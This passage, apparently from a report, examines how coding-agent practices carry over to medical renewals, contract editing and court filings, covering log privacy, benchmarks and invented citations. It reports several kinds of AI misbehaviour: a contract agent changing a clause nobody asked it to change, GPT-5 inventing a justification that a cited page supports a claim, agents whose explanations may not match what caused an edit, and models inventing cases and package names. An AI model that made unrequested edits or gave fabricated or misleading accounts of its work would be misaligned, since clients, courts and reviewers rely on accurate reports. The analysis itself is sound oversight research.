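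The engineer's search could therefore be lawful if the clinic ordered it as a check on the quality of its care. If the engineer's employer ran the same search, on the same software and conversations, to develop its next product, it would usually need the patients' permission or records without identifying information. Lawyers face a comparable limit because they owe their clients a duty of confidentiality.

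Removing patients' identities requires more than deleting their names. One standard method under HIPAA removes 18 types of identifiers, including every date more specific than the year. Without exact dates, an engineer can't tell whether a worrying blood test came before or after the renewal. Patients also mention employers, relatives and unusual events in conversation, and a program may fail to remove them. An expert can approve a method that removes less information, but this takes time.

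Regulation as a medical device can make an AI product easier to monitor, because HIPAA lets a clinic disclose patient information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product for safety purposes, such as reporting harm and watching for problems after sale. A company that keeps its product outside device regulation can change it faster but can't rely on this provision to get patient records.

The EU has a similar conflict between keeping logs and protecting health data. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or the public interest in safe medical devices. It also limits the data used to what the stated purpose requires, so the duty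 to keep logs does not by itself entitle every engineer to read them.

These limits can hide mistakes. A medical company that uses a model to search its logs may be unable to check all of the model's labels, as happened in Anthropic's study of agents' actions. The search still uses patient information.

But privacy also supports safety when an agent depends on what patients tell it, as Doctronic's does. If patients think a software company's staff will read their answers, some may not mention heavy drinking, a pregnancy or an antidepressant. The agent would then renew prescriptions based on incomplete information, and the omissions would not appear in the logs.

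A company can reduce the conflict by recording the score, threshold, drug and decision separately from the conversation. Many engineers could work with those fields once identifying information is removed, while a few authorized clinicians read the full conversations. In the invented example, engineers could see that the three dangerous renewals scored 22, 25 and 28, but someone would still have to read what the patients said to learn why the agent scored them so low.

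## A contract-editing agent modelled on coding agents

Coding practices seem easier to apply to contracts than to medicine because a contract, like a program, is text in a file. An agent can copy it, edit the copy and show exactly what changed, and the company that built the agent can usually update the agent without asking a regulator. Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to law firms, designed its agent around this similarity between contracts and code. In a talk abstract published by Tech Europe, Legora engineer Jakob Emmerling advises other developers to reduce their problem to coding and "steal patterns that already work".

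### What Legora reused, translated and invented

Emmerling described the design at an Anthropic conference in London. Anthropic's session page, *What legal agents inherit from coding agents* (2026), confirms that he sorted coding practices into those Legora could reuse, had to translate, or had to invent. Most of the published detail comes from jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of a machine transcript that gets Emmerling's name wrong, so it deserves some caution.

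According to that summary, Legora reused plan approval, sandboxes and the approval prompt almost unchanged. The prompt appears, for example, before the agent deletes a client's documents. In a demonstration, Emmerling asked the agent to give every employee of a fictional company an extra week of vacation at Christmas. It searched the files, proposed a plan to amend the employment agreements and the policy manual, and waited for approval. It then edited copies and produced a redline for each document.

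One agreement already had a Christmas clause, and the agent changed its dates to match the others without being told to. That may have been helpful, but if the employee had negotiated those dates, the change would be the kind of overeager action that Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block. The lawyer who approved the plan might not have known that the clause existed.

Lauritzen (2026), Legora's chief technology officer, sees the same weakness in plans. In *Agents need more than a chat*, he points out that an agent may find an unusual clause in one contract only after it has started work. He likens planning to having a colleague who settles the approach with you at the start and can't be reached again before handing in the finished work, and he doubts that planning will last. He prefers written instructions for each type of clause, plus a log in which the agent records decisions it was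 unsure about so that a lawyer can reverse them later.

The sandbox only partly carries over to contract editing. Working on a copy protects the original contract, but the agent can't run that copy the way a coding agent runs a program in its sandbox.

The translated practices took more engineering. A Word file is a compressed bundle of code in which the legal text is mixed with formatting instructions. *Building an Agent for Complex Document Drafting and Editing* (Manazir and Werwath, 2026) explains the difficulty at Harvey, Legora's competitor. Making one word bold splits a paragraph into three pieces, and the "7." in front of a clause isn't stored with the clause. Both companies first tried dividing the editing among several models and had problems. Both now give the agent a simplified version of the document and let it read, edit and check its work in a loop, as a coding agent does.

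Harvey's system keeps an untouched original next to the working copy. The agent can inspect a diff of its own edits, and ordinary code then compares the two versions to produce the tracked changes that the lawyer sees. This is better than asking the agent to list its changes, because the tracked changes don't depend on the agent reporting every edit.

A lawyer who had no such display used AI to help bring a brief within its word limit. In a February 2026 court memorandum, quoted by the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the lawyer explained that they "did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes to the brief" before filing it.

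In an early test of the loop, Legora used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to translate a ten-page document into Swedish. The agent went back for paragraphs it had missed and finished in about ten minutes. This is a fair test of whether an agent finishes a long job, since anyone can spot a paragraph that is still in English, but it provides little evidence of legal accuracy.

Legora also built a linter for contracts, and Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal* lists similar checks for defined terms and broken cross-references. AI Engineer's *Agents need more than a chat* (2026), a write-up of Lauritzen's talk, describes a simple check on definitions. A program lists the terms that the contract defines and the terms that it uses. Comparing the two lists shows whether a term such as "Business Day" is used but never defined, or defined but never used.

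According to the summary, the practices Legora had to invent include citations and a grid called Tabular Review. The citations link each answer to its source passage, so a lawyer can check it quickly. In the grid, each row is a document and each column is a question, such as who the parties are. Lawyers open the source next to a cell and mark the cell as verified.

Both inventions work best when the agent has found something. If the agent reports in a cell that a contract has no clause on change of control (what happens if someone buys the company), it has no passage to cite, and the lawyer has to search the contract to confirm this. Models do sometimes report that a clause is missing when it is there, and *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 models on commercial contracts, measures these false "no related clause" answers separately.

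### The deletion of clause 7

Suppose a small company repairs freezers for a supermarket chain, and its lawyer is revising the contract. Three provisions matter:

- **Clause 7.1:** if a repair is late, the repair company credits the supermarket $500.
- **Clause 7.2:** the repair company's total liability under the contract is limited to $200,000.
- **Clause 12:** subject to clause 7, the repair company pays for any food lost because of a late repair.

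The two sides have agreed to drop the $500 credits. The lawyer tells the agent to take them out, and the agent deletes all of clause 7.

The linter lists every clause number and every reference to one, finds that clause 12 refers to a clause that no longer exists, and warns the agent. The agent removes the words "subject to clause 7". The linter now finds nothing wrong, but the contract has lost the repair company's only cap on liability. If a freezer fails and $3 million of food spoils, the company could owe the full amount instead of $200,000.

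The repair also removed a clue, since a lawyer who saw the broken reference in clause 12 would probably have asked what clause 7 used to contain.

A crude linter might not give the warning. If Word renumbers the clauses automatically, the old clause 8, on confidentiality, becomes clause 7. A typed reference to "clause 7" that was meant for the liability clause still leads to an existing clause, but the wrong one. *LEDGER* (2026), a research system for editing long documents, includes a check that "see Section 4" still leads to an existing Section 4. To catch the renumbering, a linter would also have to compare the clause the reference leads to now with the one it led to in the original.

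Permissions don't help much either. Lauritzen describes letting a user highlight one clause so that the agent can change only that clause. This prevents a problem found in *RCBSF* (2026), a study of agents that revise contracts, where the revising agent often changed unrelated clauses with similar keywords when it wasn't given the exact text to fix. But the lawyer in the example would have highlighted clause 7, where the mistake is. The approval prompt for deleting documents wouldn't appear, because deleting a clause is an ordinary edit.

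Lauritzen suggests a better check for this case: comparing the new contract with "golden contracts" that have worked well before. If the company's earlier contracts all cap its liability, a program could flag a new one that doesn't. As AI Engineer notes, similarity doesn't prove that the wording is legally correct. The comparison also has to start from the client's interests, since the supermarket's lawyer would consider deleting the cap an excellent edit. A test for the salon website, by contrast, gives the same result whoever runs it.

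The redline shows the deleted $200,000 sentence with a line through it, and a lawyer who reads it will probably see the danger. Of the practices Legora took from coding, the redline is therefore the one that protects this client, provided somebody reads it and understands what the sentence was for.

### Will law follow engineering?

In their Legora article *2026*, Parlow and Wilson (2026) claim that law and software share "structural DNA" because both rely on precise text, reusable templates, version control and review. They say legal AI is one cycle behind coding AI.

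Pereyra (2026), in *Legal is Next*, makes a similar argument for Harvey. Coding agents can now work for hours on their own, and he expects legal agents to take over much of junior lawyers' work in the same way, leaving other lawyers to supply judgment. But he says engineering came first partly because software's output "can be tested by other machines", and he doesn't identify anything in law that could replace those tests.

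Some lawyers who write code partly agree with this. Phoenix, a litigator at the London law firm Linklaters, had no training in programming but used Claude Code to build a tool that the whole firm now uses. In *Notes From the Jagged Frontier* (2025), he expects agents to reach legal work soon, but warns that a line of code either works or fails when someone runs it, while a clause can take "years of work and millions of pounds" to debug in court.

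Bridges, who is both an engineer and a lawyer, calls the argument from software to law a half-truth in *When will legal vibe like code?* (2026). Programmers have public conventions for writing code, and linters enforce them. Law firms would have to agree on the right way to write each clause, which is difficult when they write for opposing clients. A good set of tests also pays for itself in software that may run for ten years, but much legal work is a single project, and few clients would pay for tests that run once.

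Bridges suggests building reusable tests for one type of transaction at a time. That seems right, and it implies that coding practices will transfer first to standard contracts that a company signs by the hundred. An error in a template is more serious, though, because every copy repeats it.

### What the tests of contract agents measure

There appears to be no published independent test of Legora's product. Legora (2026) announced its own benchmark, which draws on 5,161 cases, many of them from partner law firms. The company reports how models compare inside its software and cites an improvement of about 5% over two months, but it does not report how often the work is right.

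Outsiders have tested the underlying models on a set of legal tasks that Harvey wrote. A task might ask for a report on change-of-control clauses in a folder of contracts, and the work passes only if it meets every criterion on a checklist. Harvey published its own results in May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Artificial Analysis and Vals AI later published results from independent runs in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), respectively.

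| Who ran the test | Best model: tasks passed in full | Same model: criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | 7.1% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | 27.1% | 96.3% |

The three versions differ in software and grading, so the rise from 7% to 27% doesn't reliably measure progress. The graders were also AI models. Still, the last two columns show why a contract can look nearly finished but be unsafe to sign. If a model has an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 35 criteria, it has about a 27% chance of meeting them all.

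Legora objects that all-or-nothing grading treats a missed secondary deadline as seriously as a missed change-of-control clause, which no partner would do. Its own scores give important items more weight. Weighting is a reasonable way to compare products, but a lawyer who receives a draft that scored 90% still has to find what is missing.

Harvey also found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average. This practice is central to Legora's design, but the gain is modest and only a correlation. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, coding agents also gained little from tests they had written themselves.

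*WordEval* (2026) tested a narrower skill, using 303 Word documents that agents had edited on instruction. Of these, 41 either would not open in Word or failed a structural check. Human reviewers compared most of the rest with the instructions, and the published rates imply that they rejected 91 of 258. An AI judge accepted 12% of the documents the reviewers had rejected and rejected 12% of those they had accepted. It was far more accurate than the models that reviewed code for Cuadron and Gupta, which were close to guessing. The judge had an easier job, because it could see the instruction and both versions of the document, and it had to decide only whether the agent had made the requested change, not whether the change was wise.

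*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a small Japanese legal model, reports separate results for drafting contracts and finding risks in them. When the model wrote a contract from a list of agreed terms, it scored 0.829 out of 1. When it had to find the risks to its client in a clause from the other side, it covered only 24% of the points in the official commentary. The scales differ and there were only six drafting tasks, but the list of terms gave the model definite requirements to meet, as a test does for a coding agent.

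The best-known comparison with lawyers, a 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, favors the AI. Human lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). The best lawyer reached 70% and the best AI tool 73.3%, a difference of one draft across 30 tasks. The result still means that an error in an agent's draft isn't enough to show that a lawyer would have done better.

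### What partner review can catch

A partner reviewing an agent's redline is in much the same position as a programmer reviewing a pull request. The partner may read more carefully, though, because a lawyer who signs off on bad work can face a malpractice claim or professional discipline.

We don't know how many errors partners catch. No published study appears to plant errors in AI-drafted contracts and count how many lawyers find, as Anthropic's August experiment did with dangerous commands. Trials such as *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which had law students complete six legal tasks with AI tools, examine the finished work. Good work could mean that the students caught the tool's mistakes or that it made few.

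Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reaches a similar conclusion about legal AI in general. He finds that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily people notice them. New York's court system nonetheless relies on lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully.

The nearest figure for how many errors a partner would catch when reviewing a contract comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A partner might catch a smaller share because a contract is longer than such a message, or a larger share because a partner has more time.

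The evidence on lawyers is indirect and comes from companies that sell legal software. *Why review needs to be structurally independent of drafting*, published by Definely, which makes software that checks legal documents, states that AI errors in court filings have passed both partner-level and secondary review at leading US firms. Spellbook, which sells an AI contract tool, found drafting errors in 60% of more than 3,000 contracts that public companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Canadian Lawyer's *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* gives an average rate of only 3% for high-risk problems. If Spellbook's count is roughly right, many mistakes got past ordinary legal review, though most were minor.

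Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a draft, such as a misquoted source, from omissions, such as a material fact that the draft leaves out. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but nothing in the draft shows what is missing, and Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. The loss of clause 7 is visible as a deletion in the redline, but in a clean copy it becomes an omission. A firm that sends the partner only the clean copy therefore gives up its best protection against the loss going unnoticed.

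Adding an AI reviewer may not solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions, and five types of remedy failed to make them reliable on individual notes. Physicians, by contrast, missed omissions and other errors about equally often.

Less has also been checked before a partner reviews a contract than before a programmer reviews code. The programmer usually receives a change that has already passed some tests, and can concentrate on the design. The contract has at most been through a linter that checks its references, so the partner alone has to judge whether it works. When an associate wrote the draft, the partner could at least ask why clause 7 was deleted. An agent will answer the same question, but its answer may not describe what actually led to the deletion.

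The supermarket's lawyer also reads the contract before anyone signs it. Opposing lawyers will point out mistakes that hurt their own client, but if they notice that the cap has disappeared, they may assume the change is a concession and accept it.

Once both sides have signed, the repair company can restore clause 7 only if the supermarket consents or a court corrects the mistake. Nobody may notice the problem until a freezer fails four years later. In the meantime, the firm would count the contract as a success and might use it as a golden contract for the next client.

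### Who may see the agent's log

Parlow and Wilson promise "complete audit trails" for everything that Legora's agent does. In the freezer case, the log would record when the agent deleted clause 7 and what the lawyer had asked for. It might also contain the client's documents, rejected drafts, and an instruction such as "they will accept a cap of $500,000 if pressed", which the supermarket's lawyers could use in the negotiation if they saw it.

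A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything the lawyer learns about a case. The American Bar Association's 2024 Formal Opinion 512 advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. Legal privilege, which is narrower, lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even from a court, but the client can lose it by sharing those communications with outsiders. An AI company is an outsider, at least formally, and Legora's Word add-in can read a document and send data over the internet, according to its Microsoft Marketplace listing.

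US courts have begun to rule on what this means for AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, a criminal defendant had used Claude to prepare material about his defense, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the material was not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer, the service's terms gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who had no lawyer hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as work product, or material prepared for a lawsuit, and reasoned that using a program is not the same as disclosing something to an opponent.

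Neither case involved a law firm using a business product under a confidentiality agreement, where the claim to privilege should be considerably stronger. Both are trial-court decisions, which other courts don't have to follow. But the protection in *Warner* would rarely help with a contract like the freezer one, because lawyers usually write contracts to do business, not to prepare for a lawsuit. The log would therefore have to qualify as a confidential communication for legal advice. Parts of it, such as the lawyer's instructions, might qualify, but a bare record that the agent deleted a clause at 3:14 p.m. is less likely to.

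A firm doesn't fully control whether its logs are deleted either. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users with no connection to the case. The order stayed in force until September. OpenAI said the order did not cover its Enterprise customers, so law firms have good reason to read their contracts with AI companies closely.

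Confidentiality also limits what anyone can learn from the agents' mistakes. Legora keeps its benchmark private because it contains real client cases. The company has published one sample case, but outsiders can't rerun the rest.

A law firm can reduce its exposure by keeping the full log on its own systems and deleting it after, say, 90 days, as long as it doesn't expect a dispute. An opponent then has less to demand. But when the freezer fails four years later, the firm may be unable to find out how the cap disappeared, or which other contracts the agent edited in the same way.

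## Invented citations in court filings

No outside source lists the right clauses for a contract, but anyone can look up a legal citation, which gives the name of an earlier judgment and where to find it. Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database that lets programs check a citation against more than 18 million others. Lawyers nevertheless keep filing briefs that cite hallucinated judgments, meaning ones that an AI model invented.

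The best-known example is the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

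### Why an invented package fails sooner

Coding agents make a similar mistake with packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. Suppose the agent working on the salon website tries to install a package called "salon-clock", which does not exist. The registry returns an error, and the agent chooses something else within seconds. The mistake is caught without anyone deciding to check for it, because the program can't run without the package.

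A brief that cites an invented case looks finished. The word processor saves it, the court's filing system accepts it, and the argument reads as well as it would with a real case. The mistake is found only if a judge, a clerk or an opponent looks for the judgment, perhaps weeks later. The check is easy in both coding and law, but in law someone has to choose to do it.

Software loses this advantage when an attacker registers the invented name, because the installation then succeeds and runs the attacker's code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that recent models invented package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, and that outsiders had registered some of those names, at least one of them with malware. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a program that checked coding models' package suggestions raised 179 flags, many of them for the same few names. Half of the flags were for packages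 that did not exist, and the rest were for existing packages with suspicious details.

An attacker can't easily add a judgment to a court's records, so finding a case in a court database is good evidence that it exists. Finding it through a web search is weaker evidence. A senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

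### Existence, quotation and support

A brief can cite a real case but misquote it, or cite it for something the court never decided. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors in US cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Checking whether each cited case exists would therefore have caught about half of these errors. The share may be lower among all errors, including undocumented ones, since invented cases are the easiest to notice and prove.

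Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well AI agents find each kind of error. They inserted mistakes into excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022 and gave the agents access to CourtListener and the web. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, ran a narrower test that gave models the text of the cited page, so they only had to judge whether it supported the sentence in the brief or opinion.

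| Error | Who tested it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, or a real citation with the wrong case name | Liu and colleagues, four of the five models in their agent system | Over 80% |
| Quotation with one or two words changed | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 95.2% |
| Misstated decision | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 83.2% |
| Wrong page of the right case | Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 52.8% |
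| Wrong page, with its text supplied | Verma, 14 model setups | 37% to 61% in court opinions, 52% to 83% in briefs |

An ordinary program can check whether most cited cases exist by looking them up in CourtListener, but that database is incomplete. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, wrongly reported 65.9% of these as errors, compared with 25% for GPT-5. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases, fill many of the gaps for lawyers who can pay.

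A program can also compare a quotation word for word with the opinion once it has the text. But public copies often lack the official page numbers, which partly explains why GPT-5 found only about half of the wrong page numbers.

Missing text can't explain the failures in Verma's test. In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier case on why courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number so that the citation led to a passage about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context. About two-thirds of the misses Verma examined came with a similar invented justification. A lawyer who read only the model's explanation would become more confident in the citation.

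A wrong page number is often harmless, because the case may support the point a few pages later. Verma's test is therefore a better measure of whether models read the cited page than of how often courts are misled. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so the standard is also less definite than a software test.

False alarms also limit these tools. In a test by Liu and colleagues, about 59% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were not among the inserted errors. Claude Code, running a newer Anthropic model, had a lower share of false alarms (24% of its flags) but caught only 63% of the errors.

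### What the count of court decisions shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter has had 117 so far.

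The decline is probably real, but the latest numbers are too low. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 2,184 cases on Charlotin's list as of its October 10 update. The list grew by 150 cases over the next six weeks or so, but only 117 decisions on the whole list dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The count for the third quarter may still rise. Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss, so a fall in decisions this autumn may reflect what lawyers did last spring.

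Charlotin lists only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The list leaves out errors that lawyers fixed before filing, that nobody noticed, or that judges ignored. It also covers the United States better than most other countries. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

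He credits better models and tools for most of the decline. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues, found that an older generation of legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they searched legal databases before answering (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The study's definition of hallucination included citing real sources that did not support the answer, so the figures cover more than invented cases.

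Liu and colleagues measured invented cases and mismatched names in documents written by eight generations of ChatGPT. These errors fell from around 25% of citations with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one such error at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

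Models released in 2026 may invent fewer citations. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which new models rarely or never invented academic sources. The analysis was not peer-reviewed and did not cover legal citations, but it supports Charlotin's explanation.

### An emergency motion at Sullivan & Cromwell

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the motion contained invented and misquoted legal authorities. Global Legal Post, in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, reports that the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code.

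The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of them on a Thursday, a week after the filing, according to Above the Law (2026). He called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank the firm and apologize, as Carrier Management (2026) reports, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

Sullivan & Cromwell already had AI policies and required training. Dietderich told the judge that the firm had not followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review before filing also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. That description leaves unclear whether the reviewer looked up some of the citations or only read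 the text.

Dietderich attached a list of the errors to his letter. The firm reviewed its other filings in the case, reported no further errors that it attributed to AI, and began considering whether to strengthen its training and review.

Sullivan & Cromwell had access to every database that the opposing firm could have used, but its opponent had a reason to distrust the motion. This is an advantage of litigation over contract work, where the other side may quietly accept a mistake that helps it. Opponents aren't a reliable substitute for checking, though. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal that Verma discusses, the other side apparently noticed the invented citations only after the court raised them, and the court refused to award it sanctions.

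### Who answers for the brief

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without a lawyer, to sign every court paper. By signing, they certify that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. An invented judgment can't meet that standard. As the judge in *Mata* wrote, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

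Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but using a tool doesn't transfer that duty to its maker. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a legal AI product from the company behind Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that even tools from trusted legal providers can produce errors.

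This arrangement gives the court someone who can explain the brief and be punished for it. Utah gave up part of that protection when it agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being named on the AI agent's renewals. Lawyers who co-sign a brief are also responsible for it. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 after one used ChatGPT to help write briefs and the other three signed them without checking.

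Invented citations can hurt the client more than the lawyer. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer cited 60 cases in one brief, and 14 of them did not exist. He filed more false citations after the court questioned him, including one in his response to its order. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October the court also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

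### Have sanctions changed what lawyers do?

By Vaquill's count, US decisions on invented citations involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. Many people had expected the publicity around *Mata* to prevent such filings. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

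Lawyers' use of AI also grew quickly, so sanctions may have prevented some cases even as the total rose. But lawyers who get caught often receive mild punishment or none. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and only 158, or 27%, recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

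The recent decline could mean that sanctions have started to work or that the models have improved. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, could help show which, but the quarterly totals combine the two groups. People who represent themselves have no license to lose and are less likely to follow news about legal discipline, so a fall only among lawyers would suggest that sanctions are working, while a similar fall in both groups would suggest that the models have improved.

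A direct warning doesn't always work either. In *In re Jackson Hospital*, a lawyer at one of the largest US firms filed motions with invented quotations. After the court rejected her authorities, she filed a motion to reconsider that contained more hallucinated citations. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* reports that her firm paid over $55,000 toward the other side's fees. These cases attract attention because the lawyers repeated the mistake, and lawyers who began checking after one warning rarely appear in the news.

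### A missing check or misplaced trust

Invented citations may reach a court because nobody looked them up, or because people who read the brief trusted its fluent prose and correct formatting. These explanations suggest different remedies, since a firm can require someone to look up each citation but can't easily train people to distrust a well-written brief.

For invented cases, the lack of a citation search is the better explanation. No lawyer knows every real case, so reading a brief closely doesn't reveal an invented one, but a search does, however persuasive the brief is. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a lawyer implied that she had compared her citations with legal databases by hand. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State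 Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that the judge called this "obviously false" because a manual check would have exposed the inventions at once.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist, and finds that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Editors and reviewers read papers for their arguments and seldom look up every source.

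Trust in AI output helps explain why people skip checking it. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them, believed the new version was accurate, and filed it without reviewing it or having the clerk check it again. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

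Trust is also the better explanation when a real case doesn't support the argument. A hurried reviewer finds the case, sees that it concerns the right subject, and stops there, much as GPT-5 did with the casino page. Adding a lookup to the workflow wouldn't fix this and might give the reviewer more confidence in the citation.

### A check that nobody can skip

Under most existing rules, lawyers must promise that they have checked their citations. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule on certifying AI use but declined to adopt one. A promise may remind a careful lawyer to check, but it wouldn't have stopped the lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty*.

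A mandatory check could work more like the package installer, with the filing system refusing a brief until the check is complete:

1. A program extracts every citation, looks it up in a court database and compares the case names.
2. For each citation it can't match, the filer attaches a copy of the opinion from the court or a recognized legal database.
3. A program compares every quotation with the source and highlights differences.
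4. A named person reads each cited passage next to the sentence it supports and records a decision.
5. Any later change to a citation, or to the sentence around it, repeats the relevant steps.

The attachment requirement resembles a proposal by Shay Elbaum, listed in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), that filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Without it, a system that rejected unmatched citations would block real cases that are missing from the database. The copies would need to come from a trustworthy source, since the lawyers in *Mata* also supplied copies of the invented cases.

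If the program checked the *Flycatcher* brief against a database that lacked five of the brief's 46 real cases, it would stop on 19 citations, made up of those five and 14 invented ones. The lawyer could supply opinions for the five real cases but would have to remove the other 14 citations. The program would find the problem without the court having to read the brief.

People without lawyers would need help with the second step, because many can't afford Westlaw. Liu and colleagues point to Canada, where CanLII, a free national database, has nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001. A Canadian filing system could reject a citation to a recent case that isn't in CanLII, with much less risk of blocking a real case.

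The fourth step is the hardest to enforce, because a person can click through 60 passages as quickly as programmers click through approval prompts. A model could suggest which ones to read closely. Suppose three of the 60 citations lead to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best performers, would catch two or three of them and wrongly flag about seven others. Rereading about nine passages is manageable, but the model would still miss about one in six wrong pages.

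A brief could pass every step and still rely on a case that a higher court has overturned. Commercial services called citators track this, and Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks also cites a test by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, mistakes that no citation check can catch.

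## Coding agents given purchase orders and clinical trial protocols

A court could refuse a brief until its citations have been verified, and business software already rejects some bad entries. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds a company's orders, stock, suppliers and accounts, returns an error if someone orders a product code that doesn't exist. But it usually accepts an order from a supplier that company policy forbids, unless somebody has programmed the policy into it.

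Two research teams gave coding agents work where this difference matters, one in an ERP system and the other on clinical trial protocols. The agents could usually get their code to run, but running it could not reveal most of their mistakes.

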